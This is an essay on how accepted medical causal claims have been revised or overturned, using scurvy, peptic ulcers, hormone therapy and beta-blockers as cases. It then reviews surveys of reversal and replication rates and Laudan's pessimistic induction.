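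Others credited something else. *Mr. Cameron on Nitre in Scurvy* describes an outbreak on a convict ship that left Ireland in 1828 with 216 prisoners. The surgeon thought nitre (potassium nitrate) had checked it, but he gave the nitre in vinegar or in vinegar and lemon juice. On HMS *Investigator*, a ship exploring the Arctic, scurvy took two and three-quarter years to appear. *Naval Hygiene and Scurvy*, a notice of a book by the ship's surgeon, attributes this to dry decks, warm clothing, sea-bathing and cheerfulness, and recommends having a band on board. But naval ships in those years also carried lemon juice. This explanation was easy to believe because people had long associated scurvy with dirt and depression, as *Nourishing food, clean air and exercise* points out.

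In the 1860s the navy replaced Mediterranean lemons with limes from the West Indies. If acid prevented scurvy, the switch should have made no difference, since limes are at least as sour. But limes contain much less vitamin C, and processing and storage destroyed most of what they had. People called both products "lime juice", which hid the change. Steamships had also made voyages shorter, so few crews depended on the juice long enough to discover that it was nearly useless.

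Polar crews depended on lime juice to prevent scurvy for long periods. George Nares led two naval ships to the Arctic in 1875, and although the men drank lime juice on board through the winter, about half of them developed scurvy. An official inquiry blamed Nares for sending out sledging parties without juice. Others concluded that lime juice did not prevent scurvy at all.

Some doctors defended lime juice by adding an auxiliary assumption. *Addenda to the Report of a Case of Scurvy* describes a polar crew of 28, six of whom had scurvy. There was only enough lime juice to treat the two worst cases. One man improved quickly and the other did not. The report suggests that the second man may not have improved because he was always worrying about his family and about being attacked. This explanation was hard to test. The false assumption was that every bottle of "lime juice" was equally good,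 which investigators could have tested.

The idea that the acid prevented scurvy also failed. An 1894 article on diet in *The Hospital Nursing Supplement* called it strange that the salts and acids of vegetables were not enough to prevent the disease. *The Lime-Juice Ration* (1900) called the link between scurvy and a lack of vegetables "an article of medical faith", although it also quoted a standard textbook that still recommended fresh vegetables and fruit.

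According to a rival theory, scurvy came from ptomaines, poisons that were supposed to form in decaying meat. Reginald Koettlitz, the senior doctor on Robert Falcon Scott's Antarctic expedition of 1901–04, believed this, and the expedition's doctors inspected tinned meat before the men ate it. Scurvy broke out anyway, and fresh seal meat cured it. As in the swamp test, both the false theory and the true one predicted the cure, because fresh meat has not decayed and also contains some vitamin C.

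In 1907 the Norwegian researchers Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich found that guinea pigs fed only on grain developed scurvy, and that fresh vegetables or lemon juice prevented it. They were lucky in their choice of animal, because rats and most other mammals make their own vitamin C. Researchers could now measure how well different foods prevented scurvy. In 1918 a team at the Lister Institute in London reported that fresh lime juice was only about a quarter as effective as fresh lemon juice, and that preserved lime juice was almost worthless. In 1932 chemists identified vitamin C.

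About forty years passed between the Nares expedition and an explanation of what had gone wrong. The new claim is more exact. People who get enough vitamin C do not get scurvy, and people who go without it for long enough do. A single well-documented case could refute either statement, whereas "lime juice prevents scurvy" did not specify how much juice, what kind or how old.

### Peptic ulcer

A peptic ulcer is an open sore in the lining of the stomach or the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine. For most of the twentieth century, doctors held that excess stomach acid caused ulcers and that stress and habits such as smoking contributed. *The co-evolved Helicobacter pylori and gastric cancer* calls the view that stress and lifestyle caused ulcers a "long-standing dogma", but there was good evidence for the acid account. Ulcers form where acid reaches the lining, and from the 1970s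 drugs that reduce acid healed most of them within weeks. The ulcers usually returned after patients stopped the drug, but this did not refute the account, because the acid returned too.

Few doctors suspected that an infection caused ulcers, since most believed that bacteria could not survive in stomach acid. *Helicobacter pylori Infection* reports that some early studies had found curved bacteria in people with ulcers, but that interest declined after an American investigation of 1,180 stomach samples found none in 1954. That investigation used a stain that shows the bacteria poorly. Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, saw them in 1979 with a silver stain, and he and Barry Marshall grew them in the laboratory in 1982. The species, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, survives by producing ammonia, which neutralises the acid around it.

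In 1984 Marshall and Warren reported in *The Lancet* on 100 patients having a stomach examination. They found the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in 58 of them, including all 13 with duodenal ulcers. But the bacteria might have settled in stomachs that were already inflamed. To test this, Marshall and another doctor, Morris, each drank a suspension of the bacteria. Kate, Maroju and Ananthakrishnan recount in *Helicobacter pylori Infection and Upper Gastrointestinal Disorders* (2013) that this caused gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, and that the same bacteria could then be recovered from the lining. Unlike Pettenkofer, Marshall needed to show only that a germ can cause a disease, so one clear case was enough. However, he had shown this only for gastritis, and most people with gastritis never get an ulcer.

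Trials of antibiotics supplied the missing evidence. In a trial published in 1988, Marshall, Warren and colleagues treated 100 patients who had both a duodenal ulcer and the infection. Among patients whose ulcers healed, the ulcer returned within a year in 84 per cent of those still infected but only 21 per cent of those who had lost the infection. These two groups were not randomly assigned, so they may have differed in other ways. An Austrian trial published in 1993 avoided this problem by comparing randomly assigned groups. All 104 patients received an acid-reducing drug, and a random selection of them also received antibiotics. Ulcers returned within a year in 8 per cent of patients on antibiotics and 86 per cent of the others.

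In 1994 an expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for all ulcer patients with the infection, twelve years after Marshall and Warren first grew the bacteria. The two received the Nobel Prize in 2005.

Much of the acid account survived. The review *Is Helicobacter pylori Infection the Primary Cause of Duodenal Ulceration* attributes ulcers to acid attacking a lining whose defences have failed. Infection weakens the defences, while genes, smoking and the amount of acid also affect the outcome. This explains why fewer than 10 per cent of people ever get a duodenal ulcer, although infection is very common. Acid-reducing drugs healed ulcers without curing the disease because they removed one component cause only while patients took them, and left the lining inflamed. Doctors still usually prescribe such a drug with the antibiotics.

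*H. pylori* is not necessary for ulcers either, contrary to the 1989 slogan "No *H. pylori*, no ulcer". Early studies found the bacterium in 90 to 100 per cent of patients with duodenal ulcers. But *A collection of the etiological theories, characteristics, and observations/phenomena of peptic ulcers* cites reports that 30 to 40 per cent or more of such patients were uninfected in countries where the infection is rare. A 2026 Brazilian consensus statement, *VTH BRAZILIAN CONSENSUS CONFERENCE ON HELICOBACTER PYLORI INFECTION*, cites a Korean study of 26,785 people in which the infection accounted for 41.8 per cent of ulcer disease, aspirin and similar painkillers for 36.1 per cent, and unknown causes for 22.1 per cent. The bacterium's share can fall even if it is as harmful as before, because as fewer people carry it and more take painkillers, a larger proportion of the remaining ulcers have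 other causes.

Stress may still play a small role in causing ulcers. *Stress-induced hemorrhagic gastric ulcer after successful Helicobacter pylori eradication* (Moriya, Uehara and colleagues, 2011) describes two men who developed bleeding ulcers under psychological stress after treatment had removed the infection. If the tests for the bacteria were right, these cases refute the claim that ulcers require the infection. They are weaker evidence that stress was the cause, because some ulcers have no known cause and many people are under stress.

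### Hormone therapy and heart disease

Hormone therapy replaces some of the oestrogen that women lose at menopause. Women take it mainly for symptoms such as hot flushes, but by the 1990s many doctors also believed that it lowered women's risk of coronary heart disease after menopause.

The evidence came from studies that followed women who had chosen whether to take hormones. *Estrogen Receptor and Vascular Aging* reports that in the Nurses' Health Study, one of the largest, women on hormones had a 45 per cent lower risk of cardiovascular disease. *Advances in hormone replacement therapy* reports that across more than 40 such studies, women who had used hormones had a 40 to 50 per cent lower risk of coronary disease. The studies agreed closely, but women who took hormones also tended to be healthier and better off than those who did not, and this confounding could bias every study in the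 same direction.

The Women's Health Initiative (WHI) avoided that problem by randomly assigning women aged 50 to 79 to hormones or a placebo. It tested oestrogen with a progestin, a second hormone that protects the womb lining, in 16,608 women, and oestrogen alone in women who had had their wombs removed. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* reports that the investigators stopped the combined treatment in 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, because it was doing more harm than good. *Cardiovascular Risk/Benefit Profile of MHT* reports that by then the rate of coronary disease was 29 per cent higher with the hormones than with placebo, and the rate of blood clots in the veins was twice as high. The increase in coronary disease amounted to about seven extra cases a year for every 10,000 women. Oestrogen alone, tested until 2004, did not appreciably change coronary risk.

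If the therapy had cut coronary disease by 40 per cent in women like these, a trial of this size would almost certainly have detected it. In January 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) changed the labels of the whole class of drugs, according to CancerNetwork's *FDA Removes Black Box Warning for Breast Cancer*.

But most women in the earlier studies had started hormones around menopause, while women in the WHI were 63 on average and typically at least twelve years past it. Investigators therefore divided the WHI results by age and by time since menopause. A figure below 1 means less coronary disease with hormones than with placebo:

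| Combined hormones, by years since menopause | Relative risk | Oestrogen alone, by age | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 0.89 | 50–59 | 0.63 |
| 10–19 | 1.22 | 60–69 | 0.94 |
| 20 or more | 1.71 | 70–79 | 1.11 |

Both columns fit the timing hypothesis, which is that hormones help healthy arteries soon after menopause but harm arteries that are already diseased. *A Reappraisal of Women's Health Initiative Estrogen-Alone Trial* mentions further support from primate experiments and from scans showing less calcium in the coronary arteries of women in their fifties who had taken oestrogen. But KEEPS, a later trial in healthy women who had recently reached menopause, found no significant difference in the state of their arteries after four years.

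The WHI figures are also less decisive than they look. *Risks, Benefits, and Treatment Modalities of Menopausal Hormone Therapy* gives slightly different hazard ratios, which compare the rates at which something happens in two groups. For oestrogen alone, they are 0.60 for women in their fifties and 1.09 for women in their seventies. The 95 per cent intervals, which show the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, run from 0.35 to 1.04 and from 0.80 to 1.49. On the logarithmic scale that statisticians use for ratios, the two results are about 1.9 standard errors apart, so a test at the usual 5 per cent level does not quite reject the claim that age makes no difference. After 18 years, deaths from cardiovascular disease were equally common with hormones and placebo, and this result did not differ significantly by age.

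The FDA returned to the question after an expert panel met in July 2025. On 10 November, it announced that it would remove boxed warnings, the most prominent kind, from menopausal hormone therapies (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA to remove boxed warnings from hormone therapies for menopause*). *FDA Approves Labeling Changes to Menopausal Hormone Therapy Products*, in the ASCO Post, reports that 29 companies proposed new labels at the FDA's request. In February 2026 the FDA approved the first six, which no longer mention cardiovascular disease, breast cancer or probable dementia in the box.

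This decision did not restore the old claim, because a drug can be safer for younger women than its old label suggested without protecting their hearts. The agency said it had not asked companies to remove the risks of cardiovascular disease and breast cancer from the less prominent warnings, according to a statement reprinted in Skyscape's *Hormone Replacement Therapies Can Help Women with Bothersome Menopausal Symptoms* (2026). It also kept the boxed warning about cancer of the womb lining for products that deliver oestrogen alone to the whole body. The WHI refuted the broad claim of protection, and the narrower claim about women who start early remains plausible but unsettled more than twenty years later.

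### Beta-blockers after a heart attack

Beta-blockers reduce the effect of adrenaline on the heart, which makes it beat more slowly and need less oxygen. In the early 1980s several randomised trials found that the drugs saved lives after a heart attack. In one American trial of 3,837 patients, 7.2 per cent of those on the beta-blocker propranolol died, compared with 9.8 per cent of those on placebo. In a 1999 analysis of 31 trials with almost 25,000 patients, beta-blockers reduced the long-term risk of death by 23 per cent (described in Cataldo Miranda, Gasevic and colleagues, 2025, *Beta-Blocker Therapy After Myocardial Infarction*). For decades doctors gave the drugs to nearly everyone who had had a heart attack.

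Unlike the claim about hormones, the claim that beta-blockers reduce deaths after a heart attack rested on randomised trials from the start. But doctors now usually reopen the blocked artery within hours (reperfusion), so less heart muscle dies. Patients also take statins and other drugs that hardly existed in 1982. A 2014 analysis of 60 trials with 102,003 patients divided the trials by whether most of their patients had received reperfusion. Beta-blockers reduced deaths by 14 per cent in trials where most had not, and by only 2 per cent, well within the range of chance, in trials where most had.

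Investigators tested the claim again in trials that produced three sets of results, published in 2024 and 2025. They randomly assigned patients to a beta-blocker or to none, without a placebo, and followed them for about three and a half years. All the trials excluded patients whose ejection fraction, the share of blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves it with each beat, was below 40 per cent. A fraction of 50 per cent or more is normal, while one below 40 per cent indicates a clearly weak heart, for which the benefit of beta-blockers is not in dispute.

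| Trial | Patients | Ejection fraction | Events counted | With beta-blocker | Without | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REDUCE-AMI | 5,020 | 50% or more | Death, heart attack | 7.9% | 8.3% | 0.96 (0.79–1.16) |
| REBOOT | 8,438 | Above 40% | Death, heart attack, admission for heart failure | 22.5 per 1,000 patient-years | 21.7 per 1,000 patient-years | 1.04 (0.89–1.22) |
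| BETAMI–DANBLOCK | 5,574 | 40% or more | Death, heart attack, heart failure, stroke, unplanned artery treatment, dangerous heart rhythms | 14.2% | 16.3% | 0.85 (0.75–0.98) |

*Beta-Blockers after Myocardial Infarction and Preserved Ejection Fraction* (Yndigegn, Lindahl and colleagues, 2024) reported that the REDUCE-AMI trial in Sweden, Estonia and New Zealand found no benefit from beta-blockers. *Beta-Blockers after Myocardial Infarction without Reduced Ejection Fraction* (Ibanez, Latini and colleagues) also reported no benefit in Spain and Italy. But *Beta-Blockers after Myocardial Infarction in Patients without Heart Failure* (Munkhaugen, Kristensen and Halvorsen, 2025) reported a 15 per cent lower rate of events with beta-blockers in Denmark and Norway.

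One possible reason is that the trials counted different events, a difference that *Focused Update on Randomized Trials in Acute Coronary Syndromes* points out. But the extra events on the Scandinavian list contributed little. Unplanned artery treatment was equally common in both groups, and strokes were slightly more common with beta-blockers. The largest difference was in new heart attacks, which 5.0 per cent of patients had with the drugs and 6.7 per cent without. REBOOT also counted heart attacks and found 143 in each group.

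*Treatment Effect of Beta-Blocker Therapy After Acute Myocardial Infarction* suggests that BETAMI–DANBLOCK had more patients with slightly weak hearts than REBOOT, and fewer taking the other modern drugs, so beta-blockers could help more. The difference in heart function was small. About 15 per cent of patients in BETAMI–DANBLOCK had ejection fractions of 40 to 49 per cent, compared with 12 per cent in REBOOT. The difference in other drugs may matter more, but chance could also explain much of the disagreement between the trials, since hazard ratios from 0.89 to 0.98 lie within both trials' confidence intervals.

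The investigators then pooled their data with those of a smaller Japanese trial. In *Beta-blockers after Myocardial Infarction with Normal Ejection Fraction*, Kristensen, Rossello and colleagues (2025) analysed the 17,801 patients with an ejection fraction of at least 50 per cent, counting deaths, heart attacks and heart failure in every trial. At least one of these events occurred in 8.1 per cent of patients with beta-blockers and 8.3 per cent without, a hazard ratio of 0.97, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.07. For deaths alone, the hazard ratio was 1.04, with an interval from 0.89 to 1.21. The 23 per cent reduction in deaths seen in the old trials is therefore far outside the range that fits the data for these patients.

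The result was different for patients with slightly weak hearts. *β blockers after myocardial infarction with mildly reduced ejection fraction* (2025) pooled data on 1,885 patients with ejection fractions of 40 to 49 per cent. There were 106 events among the 991 patients on beta-blockers and 129 among the 894 not on them, a hazard ratio of 0.75 with a confidence interval from 0.58 to 0.97.

The difference between the ratios of 0.75 below 50 per cent and 0.97 above it is not quite enough on its own to rule out that beta-blockers work equally well in both groups, since the two are about 1.8 standard errors apart on the logarithmic scale. The established benefit in patients with clearly weak hearts is a further reason to expect a larger effect in those with slightly weak ones. Cosentino, Cutore and colleagues (2026) also note in *Beta-Blocker Therapy After Acute Myocardial Infarction* that the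 boundaries of 40 and 49 per cent come from the design of the trials, not from any known biological threshold.

The trials had other limits. Between 11 and 18 per cent of patients switched groups within a year, which would tend to hide a benefit. Investigators also excluded people who needed beta-blockers for another reason, such as an irregular heartbeat, so the pooled result is no reason for those people to stop taking them. In BETAMI–DANBLOCK, about half of those screened were ineligible despite an ejection fraction above 40 per cent.

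Trials have also tested whether other patients can safely stop after taking the drugs for a year or more. In ABYSS, a French trial of 3,698 patients, those who stopped had a 16 per cent higher rate of death, heart attack, stroke or admission to hospital for heart or artery problems. The American College of Cardiology's *SMART-DECISION* (2026) describes a South Korean trial of 2,540 patients in which stopping was "noninferior", meaning the results excluded any harm above a limit set in advance. Cosentino and colleagues report a hazard ratio of 1.09 for stopping in a pooled analysis of both trials. The upper end of the interval was 1.24, so stopping narrowly met the noninferiority limit of 1.25.

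Guidelines have changed more slowly than the evidence. The American guidelines of 2025 still strongly recommended starting beta-blockers early for every patient who could safely take them. Jernberg, who worked on REDUCE-AMI, argues in *Beta-blockers after myocardial infarction* (2026) that guidelines should stop recommending routine long-term use for patients with a normal ejection fraction and no other reason to take the drugs. This seems right on the pooled evidence, and the trials that support it came more than forty years after the first ones.

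### Four kinds of revision

| Kind of revision | What happens | Clearest example |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection | A better test, in the people the claim was about, goes against it | Hormone therapy lowers the risk of coronary disease in women after menopause |
| Narrower scope | The claim holds for some people or circumstances but not for all those it once covered | Beta-blockers save lives after a heart attack |
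| Changed mechanism | Most of the old observations stand, but a different cause or set of causes explains them | Excess acid causes ulcers |
| Mistaken rejection | The claim is true, and people give it up because another assumption is false | Citrus juice prevents scurvy |

How a revision is classified depends on how precisely the claim is stated. "Hormone therapy protects women after menopause" failed, but if the timing hypothesis is right, a claim of protection only for women just past menopause would have needed no revision. "Excess acid is enough to cause an ulcer" is false, but "acid is a component cause of most ulcers" was true before 1982 and still is. Scurvy involved both a changed mechanism and a mistaken rejection, because the doctors who trusted lemon juice in 1800 were right that it worked but often wrongly credited its acid.

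Investigators rarely had to withdraw their observations. Women who chose hormones did have less heart disease, acid-reducing drugs healed ulcers, and propranolol saved lives in the hospitals of 1982. The main exception is the 1954 search that missed the stomach bacteria. Most of the mistakes came from inferring a cause from the observations, or from extending the findings to people and treatments unlike those in the study.

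Evidence against a broad causal claim can lead people to narrow the claim or to mistakenly reject it. Recent trials count against the claim that beta-blockers help every patient after a heart attack. Cardiologists asked which patients the drugs still help, and kept that part of the claim. Scurvy among men who drank lime juice refuted the claim that every kind of lime juice prevents scurvy, but many doctors in the late nineteenth century gave up on citrus juice without asking which juice had worked.

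## How often accepted causal claims are later overturned

Histories of medicine focus on claims that failed, so four revised claims don't show how many of today's accepted claims will fail. Several researchers have tried to measure the rate by checking what became of a large set of published claims. Poynard, Munteanu and colleagues (2002), in *Truth Survival in Clinical Research*, did this for conclusions about liver disease, and Ioannidis (2005), in *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research*, did it for highly cited clinical studies. Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013), in *A decade of reversal*, and Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, looked at tests of practices that doctors had already adopted. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the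 replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, reran studies of human behaviour.

| Survey | What it covered | What counted as overturned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poynard and colleagues | 474 conclusions about cirrhosis and hepatitis, 1945–1999 | A panel of six specialists judged the conclusion false | 21% false, 19% obsolete, 60% still true |
| Ioannidis | 45 highly cited studies reporting that a treatment worked, 1990–2003 | A study of similar or larger size, or with better controls, found that it did not work | 16% contradicted, 16% too strong, 44% replicated, 24% unchallenged |
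| Prasad and colleagues | 363 articles testing established medical practices, 2001–2010 | The practice was no better than a lesser treatment | 40% reversed, 38% reaffirmed, 22% inconclusive |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 1,644 randomised trials of established practices, 2003–2017 | The practice was no better than an earlier or lesser one, and no systematic review disagreed | 24% reversed |
| Tyner and colleagues | 274 claims from papers in the social and behavioural sciences, 2009–2018 | A repeat study found no statistically significant effect in the same direction | 45% not replicated |

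### Judging old conclusions

Poynard and colleagues copied out the main conclusion of each article and asked six liver specialists whether it was true, obsolete or false. The specialists did not know who had reached the conclusion, when, or by what method. Poynard and colleagues used these verdicts to calculate a "half-life of truth" of 45 years.

The phrase is misleading because the calculation counted obsolete conclusions as failures. When a better drug arrives, the conclusion that an older one works can become obsolete while still being true, but a conclusion that a drug doesn't work is unaffected. This may partly explain why an estimated 68 per cent of negative conclusions from randomised trials survived for 50 years, compared with only 14 per cent of positive ones.

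The original calculation also treated every failed conclusion as if it had lasted until 2000, so a conclusion from 1950 that was refuted in 1955 would have counted as surviving for 50 years. *Hirsch Index and Truth Survival in Clinical Research* (Poynard, Thabut and colleagues, 2010) corrected this by estimating when each conclusion had failed, and again reported a half-life of 45 years. By 2009, the specialists had changed their verdicts on only five conclusions, one of them from false to true.

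The main weakness is that the verdicts are opinions. Specialists will usually call a conclusion true if it agrees with what they and their colleagues now believe, whether or not anyone has retested it. A similar panel in 1975 would probably have approved "excess acid causes ulcers". Only 294 of the 474 articles were about treatment, so many of the conclusions may not have been causal claims.

### Checking famous studies against later ones

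Ioannidis took clinical studies cited more than 1,000 times and looked for later or simultaneous research on the same question instead of relying on a panel. He called an effect too strong if the later research found half the benefit or less, or found that the benefit was brief or limited to certain settings.

Eleven of the 45 studies had no adequate retest. For example, nobody had run another trial similar to RALES, which tested spironolactone. Of the 34 that other researchers did retest, 7 (21 per cent) failed outright and another 7 had reported too strong an effect.

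These figures rest on fewer separate claims than they seem to. The seven contradicted studies covered only four treatments, since three were about vitamin E and heart disease and two were about hormone therapy. Six of the 20 replicated studies were about lowering cholesterol.

Five of the six studies without random assignment reported effects that were later contradicted or found to be too strong, compared with 9 of the 39 randomised trials. This fits the usual worry about confounders, but Poynard and colleagues found almost no difference in research on liver disease, where 87 per cent of conclusions from non-randomised studies were still accepted after 20 years, and 85 per cent of those from randomised trials. Ioannidis suggests that researchers are more likely to test a non-randomised finding if it is famous. If so, many of the liver disease findings may still be accepted because nobody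 tested them.

Da Costa, Neves and Amaral (2024), in *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)*, repeated the exercise with more recent studies and got a much better result. Of the 24 studies with a valid replication, 20 held up. But the other 65 studies in the sample had no valid replication, so the failure rate for all 89 could be anywhere from about 4 per cent, if all 65 are right, to 78 per cent, if all 65 are wrong.

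### What a medical reversal refutes

In the two surveys of medical practices, a reversal does not necessarily refute the claim that a treatment works. Herrera-Perez and colleagues describe one reversal involving colon cancer that has spread to the liver. Some doctors delivered chemotherapy directly into the liver's artery, expecting it to work better there than in a vein. Patients lived for a median of 14.7 months when treated through the artery and 14.8 months when treated through a vein. This counts against the claim that the artery is better, but chemotherapy may prolong life either way.

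Other reversals are failures to detect a benefit, which is weak evidence that there is none. In a trial of about 161,000 women, the relative risk of death from breast cancer with yearly screening from around the age of 40 was 0.83 (95 per cent interval 0.66 to 1.04). Herrera-Perez and colleagues count this as a reversal, although the result is consistent with screening preventing a third of these deaths. They also count two trials of bypass surgery on a beating heart as two reversals, so their total of 396 is not a count of separate practices.

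The researchers looked for a systematic review of each practice to guard against mistakes. Reviews confirmed 209 of the reversals, were inconclusive about 109, and did not exist for the other 78. Counting only the confirmed reversals would lower the reversal rate among trials of established practices from 24 to 13 per cent.

The 40 per cent that Prasad and colleagues report comes from a single journal, the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Its editors may prefer surprising results, and a trial that overturns a common practice is more surprising than one that supports it.

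### Repeating studies in the social sciences

Tyner and colleagues avoided some of these problems by running new tests. Their project was part of a programme involving 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). The teams used the original materials where they could, and other researchers reviewed each plan in advance. The teams replicated 151 of the 274 claims, or 55 per cent. Some papers contributed several claims, and the rate is 49 per cent when each paper counts equally. Earlier projects had also replicated about half of the findings they tested.

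The success rate here too depends on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions and got rates from 29 to 75 per cent. The highest rate came from pooling the old data with the new, which favours success because the old data were already positive.

Effect sizes are more informative than the number of successful repeats. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the repeats, so the share of variation that the supposed cause accounted for fell from about 6 per cent to 1 per cent. Some shrinkage was inevitable because the project repeated only positive results, which include more chance overestimates than underestimates.

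This survey is also an imperfect guide to causal claims. It covered quantitative claims of any kind, some of which may have been only about associations. The teams initially chose papers at random, but they completed replications for 164 of the 1,500 eligible papers, mostly ones they had the time, money and expertise to replicate.

### Why retested claims are not typical

Researchers seldom pay for a large trial of a practice that nobody doubts, so a survey of retested claims can overstate how often accepted claims are false. Suppose doctors accept 1,000 causal claims, of which 100 are doubtful and 900 are solid. If half of the doubtful claims and 2 per cent of the solid ones are false, there are 68 false claims, or about 7 per cent of the total. If researchers retest 80 of the doubtful claims and 20 of the solid ones, they should expect about 40 per cent of the retested claims to fail, nearly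 six times the true rate among all 1,000.

The 40 per cent in Prasad and colleagues' survey might have arisen this way, but nobody knows how doubtful the tested practices were beforehand. Selection can also hide failures. Ioannidis notes that doctors may consider it unethical to repeat a trial when the first result seems overwhelming, since half the patients would go without the treatment. Some of the claims that are never retested could be wrong, and a survey that relies on expert opinion would count them as upheld.

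Retests can be wrong too. Herrera-Perez and colleagues checked possible reversals against systematic reviews, which gave a clear answer on 228 and contradicted 19 of those, or 8 per cent. In cancer medicine, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* reports that reviews confirmed 20 possible reversals and contradicted four, or 17 per cent of those with a clear answer. These figures may underestimate how often such trials mislead, because a review that includes the trial being checked is not fully independent of it.

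Even large repeat studies can miss small effects. The typical repeat in Tyner and colleagues' project had a 99.6 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one. But a study of the median size, 545 people, will miss a true correlation of 0.10 about one time in three. The new study may also differ from the old one in a way that matters, as when a treatment that helped patients in 1985 does little for patients who now take other drugs as well.

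A successful replication does not establish a causal claim, because it may share confounders with the original study, as Tyner and colleagues warn.

### Laudan's argument from past failures

Surveys of individual findings cover a few decades, but the philosopher Larry Laudan drew on the whole history of science. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), he listed a dozen theories that had been successful in their day and that scientists now reject. They include the theory that disease comes from an imbalance of four bodily fluids, the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric, and the theory that light travels through an ether. The argument that philosophers have built on such cases runs roughly as follows:

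1. Many past theories explained and predicted observations well.
2. By present standards most of them were false, and some of the things they described do not exist.
3. So success is not a reliable sign that a theory is true.
4. The main reason for believing present theories is that they are successful.
5. So present theories are probably false in important ways too.

Laudan was mainly defending the third step against philosophers who held that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least close to the truth. The full argument is known as the pessimistic induction.

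One reply to Laudan's list is that it mixes early theories with mature ones. The theory of bodily fluids made few exact predictions, so its success was easy to achieve, and modern medicine is not much like it. This reply rules out many of Laudan's examples but not all. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel submitted a wave theory of light for a prize in Paris. Siméon Poisson, one of the judges, objected that it implied a bright spot in the middle of a small disc's shadow, which seemed absurd. François Arago tried the experiment and found the spot. The theory had passed a very severe test, yet nineteenth-century physicists took the waves to be movements of an ether that does not exist.

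The philosopher Ludwig Fahrbach argues that scientists have done most of their work since the mid-twentieth century, and that their best theories have been stable since then. This is some reason for confidence, because the amount of testing matters more than the number of years. But astronomers tested Newton's theory of gravity for two centuries before Einstein replaced it.

A better reply is that much of a theory survives when scientists replace it. Worrall pointed out in 1989 that Fresnel's equations for how much light a surface reflects reappear in James Clerk Maxwell's later theory of light as electromagnetic waves. Causal claims often survive similarly. Lemon juice still cures scurvy, although not because of its citric acid, and draining swamps still reduces malaria. Laudan's examples mostly concern hidden things and processes, so they give more reason to doubt an accepted mechanism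 than to doubt that changing one thing changes another. Claims of the second kind also fail, as the one about hormone therapy and heart disease did, but the surveys of trials are better evidence than Laudan's examples of how often this happens.

The pessimistic induction is an inference from past theories to present ones, so anyone who agrees with Popper that past cases give no reason to expect anything of new ones cannot use it to predict that today's theories will fail. People who accept induction can use it, but they have to ask whether the past theories are a fair sample. Laudan chose his examples because they had failed, and nobody has a full list of successful theories to calculate a failure rate from.

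The philosopher Peter Lewis found a further gap, in the third step. Suppose every true theory succeeds and 5 per cent of false ones do. If only 10 of 1,000 early theories were true, about 50 false ones would have succeeded, and most successful theories would have been false. If 500 of 1,000 theories are true today, only about 25 false ones succeed, and 95 per cent of successful theories are true. A long list of successful theories that turned out to be false therefore cannot by itself show whether success is a good sign of truth, because nobody knows what proportion of theories was true in either period.
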